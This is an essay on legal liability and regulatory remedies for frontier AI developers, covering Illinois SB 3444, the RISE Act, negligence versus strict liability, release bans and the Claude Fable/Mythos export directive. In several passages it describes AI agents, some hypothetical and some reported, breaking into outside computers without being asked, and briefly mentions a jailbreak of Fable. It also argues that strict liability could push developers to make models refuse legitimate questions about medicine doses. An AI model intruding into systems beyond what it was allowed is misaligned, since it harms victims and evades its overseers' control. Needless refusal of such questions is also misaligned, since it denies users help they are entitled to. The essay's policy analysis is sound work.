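### Two bills that would protect careless developers

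Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. The bill would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" if it had published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before release, and published a report summarising the test results. The protocol is a high-level summary of how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its model weights. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

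The bill does not require the protocol to be good. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated.

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or cost more than $100 million. Ordinary law still applies to smaller disasters, so if a developer's carelessness killed 60 people and injured nobody else, the families could sue for negligence, but if it killed 600, they could not.

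One respectable reason to limit liability for the largest disasters is that no company can pay for them in full. When Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957, it paired the limit with a scheme to compensate victims, which SB 3444 does not include.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026) reports a spokesperson's argument that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", which exaggerates a little, because a reckless developer would still have to pay. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that intention would be very hard to prove where AI is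 involved. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, on a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question was simpler than the bill, but the result suggests that the bill would have been hard to defend in public.

By May, OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that the company's representative told the Illinois Senate it did not support the liability shield and had been "silent" on that provision when it testified. The bill's sponsor had earlier described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. A bill sent back this way has usually stalled.

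Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly outside audit. State officials will enforce it, and victims gain no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

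The federal bill, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, is narrower. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, concerns AI that a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses in work for a client. The developer would be immune from civil claims over the system's errors if it published a model card (a technical description of the system and its limits) and the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, and told professionals about known failures. The immunity would not cover "recklessness or willful misconduct".

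Suppose a doctor asks an AI system about a drug, and the system gives a dose that is ten times too high. Under the RISE Act, an injured patient could sue the doctor for failing to check the dose, but could not sue the developer for careless testing. If the doctor had checked with reasonable care, the patient might recover nothing. The bill's definition of an error includes false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", so the immunity covers the kind of mistake that negligence law exists to address.

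The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and that disclosure would let professionals choose their tools sensibly. That argument is fair for a surgeon who can compare several systems and reject a bad one, but weaker for faults that the developer never looked for and so could not disclose. The developer's duty to update its documents within 30 days begins only when it discovers a new and material failure.

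In July 2026, PolicySoup still listed the RISE Act of 2025 as in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Florida's complaint against OpenAI uses the word "reckless" to add blame to claims that the state could bring without alleging recklessness. Under SB 3444, victims of a catastrophe would have to prove recklessness to win any compensation. Anything that makes recklessness hard to prove, such as a warning that never reached anyone senior, would then protect the developer from paying ordinary compensation. Critics who treat recklessness as the test of whether a developer did wrong should therefore word that claim carefully, because a legislature could make recklessness a requirement for liability.

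### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence should be the main basis of liability for frontier AI, and that strict liability would make developers pay for some of the good they do. For example, a model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to compensate the wallet's owner because its model taught well. Under negligence, it would pay only if it had been careless, such as by ignoring clear signs of what the beginner intended.

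Strict liability could also affect what AI models tell people. If a developer has to pay whenever somebody misuses information about safe doses of a common medicine, it has a reason to make its model refuse to discuss doses, even though most people ask for legitimate purposes. Supporters of strict liability reply that the government can subsidise AI companies for the benefits they create. But the developer would receive a general subsidy whether or not its model answered questions about doses, so it would still save money by having the model refuse. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would solve this, though it is hard to imagine an agency running one.

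Negligence is hard to prove because the victim must show what the developer did wrong, and the evidence is inside the company. Ramakrishnan suggests a "behavioral malfunction" rule, which would let a jury infer carelessness solely from a model doing something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The rule would clearly cover the invented agent's break-ins. Under SB 3444, similar facts could instead protect the developer, because autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a person is one of the things that can qualify a large disaster for the bill's liability shield.

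Another gap in negligence is that courts usually do not award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, without injury or damage to property. In the invented example, a firm that spends $2,000 on investigators after a break-in may therefore have no claim, even if the developer was plainly careless. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to cases where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Until courts adopt that change in the law, the advantage of negligence is partly theoretical.

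Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in 2024 that negligence usefully directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. Much regulation focuses on whether the technology is safe, but a negligence case depends on whether particular people behaved reasonably, such as those who chose the test, read the result, or approved the release. A company cannot defend their conduct by pointing out that neural networks are poorly understood.

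Choi has also considered treating developers like doctors, whom courts generally judge by what competent members of the profession do. This test helps where experts disagree about good practice, but it gives the profession much more power to set its own standard than *The T.J. Hooper* allowed the tug owners. Choi did not think AI developers had earned this treatment yet. In the short term he favoured strict liability, because society did not depend on AI as it does on medicine. That reason becomes weaker as people come to rely on AI. He expected courts to move later to negligence where experts agree on standards, and to a professional test where they do not.

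Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, doubts that tort law can govern AI well under any of these standards, because judges and juries make rules one case at a time, after the harm, for systems that people use for almost everything. In a 2025 paper, he proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that would certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse.

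Ball's plan gives developers protection from liability in return for inspection, whereas SB 3444 offered it in return for published documents. Inspection is worth more than documents if the inspectors are strict. But developers may choose the most lenient certifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008, and victims would then have neither the protection of a strict inspection nor a way to sue. The government would have to oversee the certifiers to prevent this.

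### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already impose strict liability for the activities that Porcaro called ultrahazardous, which are now usually called abnormally dangerous. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an abnormally dangerous activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting, for example, meets both requirements.

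*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how strictly courts apply the first requirement. In 1979, a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago, and the yard's owner sued the shipper. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

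This makes premise 2 more useful for strict liability than for recklessness. If nobody can reliably control a frontier model, the danger remains even when developers take reasonable care, as the Restatement requires for strict liability. The critics would then not have to show that anyone was indifferent.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also requires that the activity not be in common usage. Only a few companies train frontier models, but an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it on. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of a company whose electric wires run to most buildings in a town. A chatbot that millions of people use every day looks more like electricity than like blasting. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Ramakrishnan cites a 1985 Oregon decision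 about a gun manufacturer, in which the court looked for danger in the activity itself, not in improper use. That objection is much weaker when an agent running on the developer's own machines breaks into a computer without being asked to.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible". He wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would subject developers to strict liability. Weil argues that in negligence cases, courts examine precautions one at a time and do not ask whether the company should have engaged in the activity at all. If a model causes harm that present science could neither predict nor prevent, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken", so the developer pays nothing even though it chose to run the risk.

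Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A plaintiff could make the same claim about an AI model. This seems right as a statement of the law, so critics can challenge a decision to release without proving recklessness. But "too harmful for anyone" is a hard test to meet for a product with millions of satisfied users. Weil is also still right that negligence law leaves the loss with the victim when the release was reasonable and the harm unforeseeable.

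### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for any state to adopt. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous. Developers would pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". They could not avoid liability by showing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design.

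The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, though it puts the figure in brackets so that a state can change it. Any of the following counts as catastrophic harm:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness for 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Under the bill, deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate over 12 months. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly liable, so a victim could recover everything from one developer, which could then seek contributions from the others. Businesses that only use or resell the model would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them pay its share. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.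 This foreseeability requirement brings back part of the inquiry into fault that the bill otherwise rejects, in the situation where the developer has least control.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability partly because the public cannot trust AI companies to take reasonable care. But negligence law already penalises companies that do not take care, so this is a reason to enforce that law vigorously. The paper's better reason is that frontier AI stays dangerous even with safeguards in place. The institute also argues that victims cannot prove fault when a few laboratories control the evidence. This is a real problem, but Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would solve much of it and still let a careful developer defend itself.

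The institute's bill and Illinois's SB 3444 both use thresholds of 100 victims and $1 billion to separate catastrophes from ordinary accidents. Above those thresholds, SB 3444 would have barred negligence claims, while plaintiffs would not need such a claim under the institute's bill.

### Disasters that nobody can pay for

Strict liability deters poorly when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer worth $5 billion might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. It can choose among three sets of precautions or take none. Since the developer can never pay more than $5 billion, its expected bill under strict liability is the cost of the precautions plus the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion:

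| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected bill | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A developer that cares only about money chooses the basic precautions, although the comprehensive ones would be far better for everyone else. A negligence rule can improve on this. If a court would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on them, less than $60 million, and owe nothing afterwards.

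Ramakrishnan claims that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive precautions, but these cost $200 million, whereas a developer that takes only the basic ones and accepts that it will lose in court expects to pay $60 million. Negligence therefore encourages the required care only when that care costs less than the developer expects to pay without it. Requiring at least recklessness for liability would do worse than negligence or strict liability, because a developer with the basic precautions could argue that it had tried to prevent harm, and would often pay nothing.

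Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, a court would add punitive damages for the part of the risk that the developer could never pay for. Existing law requires proof of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

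In the invented example, suppose the developer could pay at most $50 billion, and that releasing now carries a 1-in-8,300 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The part it could not pay is $950 billion, so the expected shortfall is

$950 billion / 8,300 ≈ $114 million.

This comes to about $1,270 for each victim of the 90,000 break-ins in the first 90 days, on top of $2,000 in compensation. But if only one victim in a hundred sues, each award would have to be about $127,000, or more than 60 times the compensation. That would almost certainly exceed the Supreme Court's present limits. The award would also depend on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Weil's scheme would make developers pay for a risk before it kills anyone, but creating it would probably require a statute.

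### Crimes without fault

Legislatures can also create crimes that require no proof of fault, and they have done so mainly to protect public health and safety, for example by banning the sale of contaminated food. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the chain's president, John Park, who was fined $250. The prosecutor had to prove only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he knew about the rats or meant any harm. Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct the problem.

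Penalties under the same law can include prison. After eggs from an Iowa company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, the owner and his son each received three months, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The *Model Penal Code* generally limits strict-liability offences to fines, so it would not allow these sentences.

Strict liability crimes have two advantages when the defendant is a large company. Executives who know that ignorance is no excuse have a reason to find out what is happening in their warehouses or test environments. A prosecutor also does not have to prove a guilty mind by combining what several teams knew. Krook proposes an offence of this kind, which would punish developers for public harm without proof of fault.

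A strict liability offence would be hard to define. If it were a crime to release an agent that enters other people's computers, the developer in the invented example would commit it about 1,000 times a day. Every competitor might commit it too, and prosecutors would decide whom to charge. Park could have had the warehouse cleaned, but no AI developer could be sure of complying. Strict liability is easier to defend for duties that a company can fully perform, such as keeping logs or telling a victim about an intrusion within a fixed number of days. It would suit failures like OpenAI's three-month delay in notifying Australia.

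### The same disaster under each standard

Suppose the developer in the invented example releases its agent without waiting for the better filter. Two months later, a break-in disables the computers that send out ambulances across a large region, and 120 people die. The developer had measured the rate of break-ins, but nobody senior had written anything about emergency services. The main standards would treat the families, and later developers, differently:

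| Standard | What must be proved besides causation | Who bears unforeseeable harm | Effect on testing and disclosure | Before a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness as the minimum | Awareness of a serious risk, or in some courts an obvious one, and indifference to it | Victims | A bad result helps the victims, so ignorance can pay | Little deterrence |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Victims | Failing to test can itself be careless, but records still help the victims | Deters what courts would call careless |
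| Strict liability | Nothing about fault | Developer | Tests save money if they prevent harm | Deters, up to what the developer can pay |
| Strict-liability crime | The forbidden act or result, and for an executive the authority to prevent it | Developer, as a penalty | Depends on the duty, which can itself be to test or report | Can punish a breach before anyone is hurt |

For the families, the choice between negligence and recklessness could decide the case. In the hospital version of the example, the developer should have expected nine failures of life-critical systems in 90 days. Suppose the $20 million limited release would have halved the chance p of a disaster like this one. At $13 million for each life, 120 deaths amount to $1.56 billion. Ignoring the smaller break-ins, leaving out that precaution was negligent if

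½ × p × $1.56 billion > $20 million,

which means that p was above about 1 in 39. With nine failures to expect, a jury could easily believe that. With the same tenfold margin for indifference as before, p would have to exceed about 1 in 4, and the developer would have a good chance of persuading the jury that it did not.

The families would therefore probably win under negligence and might well lose under SB 3444. The deaths pass the bill's threshold of 100, no person directed the break-in, and breaking into a computer is a crime. The bill does not define "recklessly". If a court gave the word its criminal meaning, the developer could avoid paying because it had no memo about emergency services. The RISE Act would probably not apply, since a break-in is not a false or incomplete answer to a professional.

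Under the institute's bill, the families would have to prove only that the agent caused the deaths. They would win even if the developer had waited for the filter, tested it for a year and could not have foreseen the failure. Whether that is fair depends on what one thinks the developer did wrong. But there is a good argument for making the developer bear the loss even when nobody was to blame, because the families did nothing to create the risk and the developer earned money from it.

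That bill would not help the businesses that suffered ordinary break-ins, because 1,000 break-ins a day at $2,000 each would cause $730 million in damage over a year, short of $1 billion. Those businesses would have to rely on negligence, which may not cover purely financial loss.

The liability standard would also have affected the developer's reasons to investigate before the disaster. SB 3444 would have further discouraged testing, because a study of how break-ins affect ambulance services could have led the developer to lose its shield. Under strict liability, the developer would have had to pay for the deaths with or without the study, so it would have had no legal reason to avoid a study that might have prevented them. Strict liability does less to encourage disclosure. A developer that finds an intrusion the victim has not noticed can still save money by keeping quiet, so a separate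 duty to report is needed.

None of the civil standards would have stopped the release. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate and that regulators or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' precautions beforehand. The institute's bill lets a state attorney general seek an injunction but creates liability only for catastrophic harm, so a court might well refuse to grant one against a developer whose model had not yet caused any deaths.

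## Orders that stop further releases

A developer that must pay for the harm it causes can still choose to release a system that earns more than the harm costs. In the invented example, 1,000 break-ins a day at $2,000 each cost $2 million a day. If the agent earns $5 million a day, the developer can compensate every victim in full and carry on, a choice that Premise 5 would take away.

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished liability rules from property rules. Under a liability rule, a person may damage what belongs to someone else and pay compensation that a court sets afterwards. Under a property rule, the person needs the owner's consent first. Damages for break-ins follow a liability rule. An order barring further releases is closer to a property rule, except that a judge or an official consents on behalf of everyone at risk.

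### Why damages may not be enough

Damages deter poorly when the possible loss exceeds what the developer can pay, as the example of the $5 billion developer showed. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers will cover.

Money also cannot undo some harms, such as a leak of medical records or a death. American courts usually grant an injunction only when damages would be an inadequate remedy, and the standard reason they are inadequate is that the harm is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is itself irreversible because developers then lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

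Repeated misconduct is another reason to bar further releases. A company that pays a judgment and then repeats the conduct is treating damages as a fee, and a court may reasonably conclude that larger damages would not stop it either.

### From past fault to future releases

A bar governs future releases, so premise 5 requires a prediction as well as a finding of fault. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a court must find a real danger of another violation before it grants an injunction.

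In securities law, fault can support a prediction of future misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from the investment business. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1979), a federal appeals court listed the factors to consider: how serious the misconduct was, whether it was isolated or repeated, how deliberate it was, whether the person admits it was wrong and sincerely promises not to repeat it, and whether their work will give them another opportunity to do so. The court also required the agency to explain why a milder penalty than a permanent bar would not be enough.

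Under that approach, recklessness is good evidence for barring further releases, but it is not decisive. Suppose the hypothetical developer left out a working filter to meet a launch date. If the same managers are about to launch another agent on a similar schedule, a court has reason to expect them to be reckless again. If the board has replaced them and installed the filter, the developer is just as much to blame for the first release, but the case for stopping the second is much weaker. There would also be a strong case for stopping a model that nobody can contain, even if the company that built it had been careful and done nothing wrong.

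### Four ways to stop a model

People who want to halt releases often run together measures that work differently:

| Measure | What it stops | Usual trigger | Does it depend on fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Use of one model that is already out | A danger in that model | No |
| Bar on one developer | That developer's later releases | Its past conduct or an unmet duty | Often |
| Pre-release veto | Any covered model, if an official objects | Size or capability above a threshold | No |
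| General ban | A class of system, whoever builds it | A legislature's view of the whole class | No |

Recklessness matters mainly for a bar on one developer, because singling out a company needs a justification. Even then, a breach of duty, such as failing to publish a safety report, can trigger the bar without any inquiry into anyone's state of mind. Critics who want a recall, a veto or a general ban can drop premise 4 and argue from the danger alone.

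### Rite Aid, Cruise and a Tylenol factory

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the company's system had falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour. WHYY reported in *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* that the chain had used the system in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to settle.

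FTC official Samuel Levine condemned Rite Aid's "reckless use of facial surveillance systems" in a statement quoted in WRNJ Radio's *Rite Aid banned from using AI facial recognition*. But the agency did not have to prove recklessness. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC brought the case under section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair practices, and alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

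The FTC also charged Rite Aid with violating a 2010 data security order by failing to supervise its contractors, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. That alleged failing is different from misidentifying shoppers, but it bears on whether the FTC could trust the company's promises. The ban ends after a fixed period without any test of the technology, though Rite Aid would then need a monitoring programme for certain uses. The company had switched the system off three years before the settlement, so the ban burdened it much less than a release bar would burden an AI developer.

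California suspended Cruise much faster. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. Its main grounds were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a person at the wheel.

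The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department that its cars were safe before it could regain its permits. Its parent company, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before that happened. An open-ended suspension can therefore end a business unintentionally. Cruise's alleged lack of candour also helps explain why the department did not simply ask for a software fix, since a regulator that doubts a company's account of a crash cannot rely on its account of the repair.

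In March 2011, Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary McNeil accepted a consent decree (a court order that both sides agree to) after quality failures and repeated recalls of medicines such as children's Tylenol. The decree kept McNeil's factory in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, shut until an outside expert inspected it and certified that it met federal manufacturing rules, and the Food and Drug Administration agreed. Two other factories could stay open while they followed a timetable of repairs. The Fort Washington factory did not resume production until 2015.

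The McNeil decree is the best model for lifting a bar, because the company knew what it had to do and an independent party checked that it had done so. But the decree relied on existing manufacturing rules that other factories met. No comparable rules define when an AI agent is sufficiently controlled. All three orders were also narrow. Rite Aid could still sell medicines, Cruise could still develop its software, and McNeil could still make drugs elsewhere. An order forbidding a frontier developer to release any further model would restrict much more of its business.

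### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has a recall power for general-purpose AI. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request safety measures if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the Union as a whole. Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

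Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can make the request without showing that anyone was at fault, but it can impose the fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, and so far its AI Office has only requested information. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI Unit* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent these requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. Article 93 would fit them poorly in any case, because it covers models on the market, and OpenAI had never planned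 to release the prototype mainly responsible for the worst break-in. The article also applies to a particular model, so a developer that withdrew one could still release another.

### The Commerce Department and two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government acted against released models without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day it released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, mostly to vetted organisations. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), required it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its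 other models stayed available.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the demonstration had found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the letter was prompted by concerns Amazon's chief executive raised with the White House.

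On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in public use the next day (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The episode lasted less than three weeks.

The government's action was a recall and lends premise 5 little support, because the government did not accuse Anthropic of recklessness or stop it from releasing other models. But it does show how much trouble an order can cause when whoever issues it has not decided the conditions for lifting it. Officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to fix every jailbreak (a method of bypassing a model's safeguards) before release, which the Miami Herald said might be impossible. Anthropic suspects that no developer can achieve perfect resistance to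 jailbreaks. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new frontier models.

The directive also changed how other companies behaved. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that has watched a competitor lose its product overnight will not treat such a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion from a different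 political starting point. The United States therefore has something like a pre-release veto in practice, but the written terms are secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework covers.

### Anthropic's proposal for a blocking power

In June, two days before the directive, Anthropic (2026) had itself published a framework that would let the government block dangerous models. This went much further than its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* of a year earlier, which called for published safety plans, civil penalties and 30 days to correct a violation, but would not have let the government stop a release.

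It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It concentrates on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make those risks worse. As one option, Anthropic suggests that an agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and outside evaluation
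- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models as deployed, even with safeguards on

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The ban on further deployment is almost identical to premise 5, and it comes from a company that premise 5 is aimed at. None of the four triggers requires recklessness, so a developer that missed a deadline through an honest mistake could face a ban, though it could end the ban quickly by publishing the missing report.

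To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to sue to obtain any of these remedies. In an emergency it could impose a temporary one, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it within a set period. The agency could rely only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. A drawback is that it could not act solely because its scientists are sure that a developer and a lenient evaluator are wrong to call a model safe. Anthropic recognises that companies may seek out lenient evaluators and suggests that officials rate evaluators and sometimes assign them at random. Random assignment seems essential if the agency may not use its own judgement.

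Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) reports that Amodei, in an essay published the same day, also wanted the power limited to those four areas and protected against political favouritism. After the directive, Anthropic said it still supported a power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### The RAISE Act and the superintelligence ban

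In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that did not become law. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a risk was reasonable, without needing approval in advance. If a developer decided wrongly, the attorney general could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

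"Unreasonable risk" is the language of negligence, so the state would not have needed to show that the developer was aware of the danger. But the phrase was also imprecise. Applying the Hand formula requires an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and two well-informed people can disagree about that chance by a factor of a hundred. A developer would have had to guess which estimate a judge would later accept.

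Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition on dangerous releases. The enacted version, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

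In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The bill would ban development as well as release, and it would apply regardless of a developer's record, so its supporters do not have to prove that any company is reckless. They do have to define superintelligence and its precursors clearly enough for a court to apply. Too broad a list of traits would catch ordinary products, and developers could design around one that is too narrow. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

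### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, especially against prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. An order barring a model's release can be a prior restraint only if the model is speech.

Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects publishing a model's weights. The nearest precedent is a case from the 1990s in which a student, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence. A federal appeals court accepted that source code can be speech, since programmers read and discuss it, but later withdrew its opinion. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the algorithms people write to train a model are probably protected but the weights are not, because people don't exchange ideas by reading trillions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General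 First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also regards weights mainly as instructions for a machine. By contrast, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression, so courts should treat them as "pure speech" and give restrictions the strictest review.

The second view is stronger when applied to what a model writes than to its weights. A novelist who drafts with a chatbot is expressing herself, and an order that shuts down the chatbot takes away a tool she uses to do so. But a government can often restrict a tool because of what it does. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes this argument about weights that enable dangerous capabilities, and notes that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

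*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) is one of two Supreme Court decisions that help supporters of a bar on further releases. A New York prosecutor wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the shop from closure, since the law was aimed at prostitution and not at books. Similarly, an order against a developer whose agent breaks into computers is aimed at hacking. But New York's highest court then protected the shop under the state's own constitution because the prosecutor had not shown that milder measures would fail.

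In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about the data that China might collect. A large audience therefore doesn't guarantee that a service is safe from a ban. But Congress had passed the law after years of concern, and the owner could end the ban by taking one specific step, selling the app.

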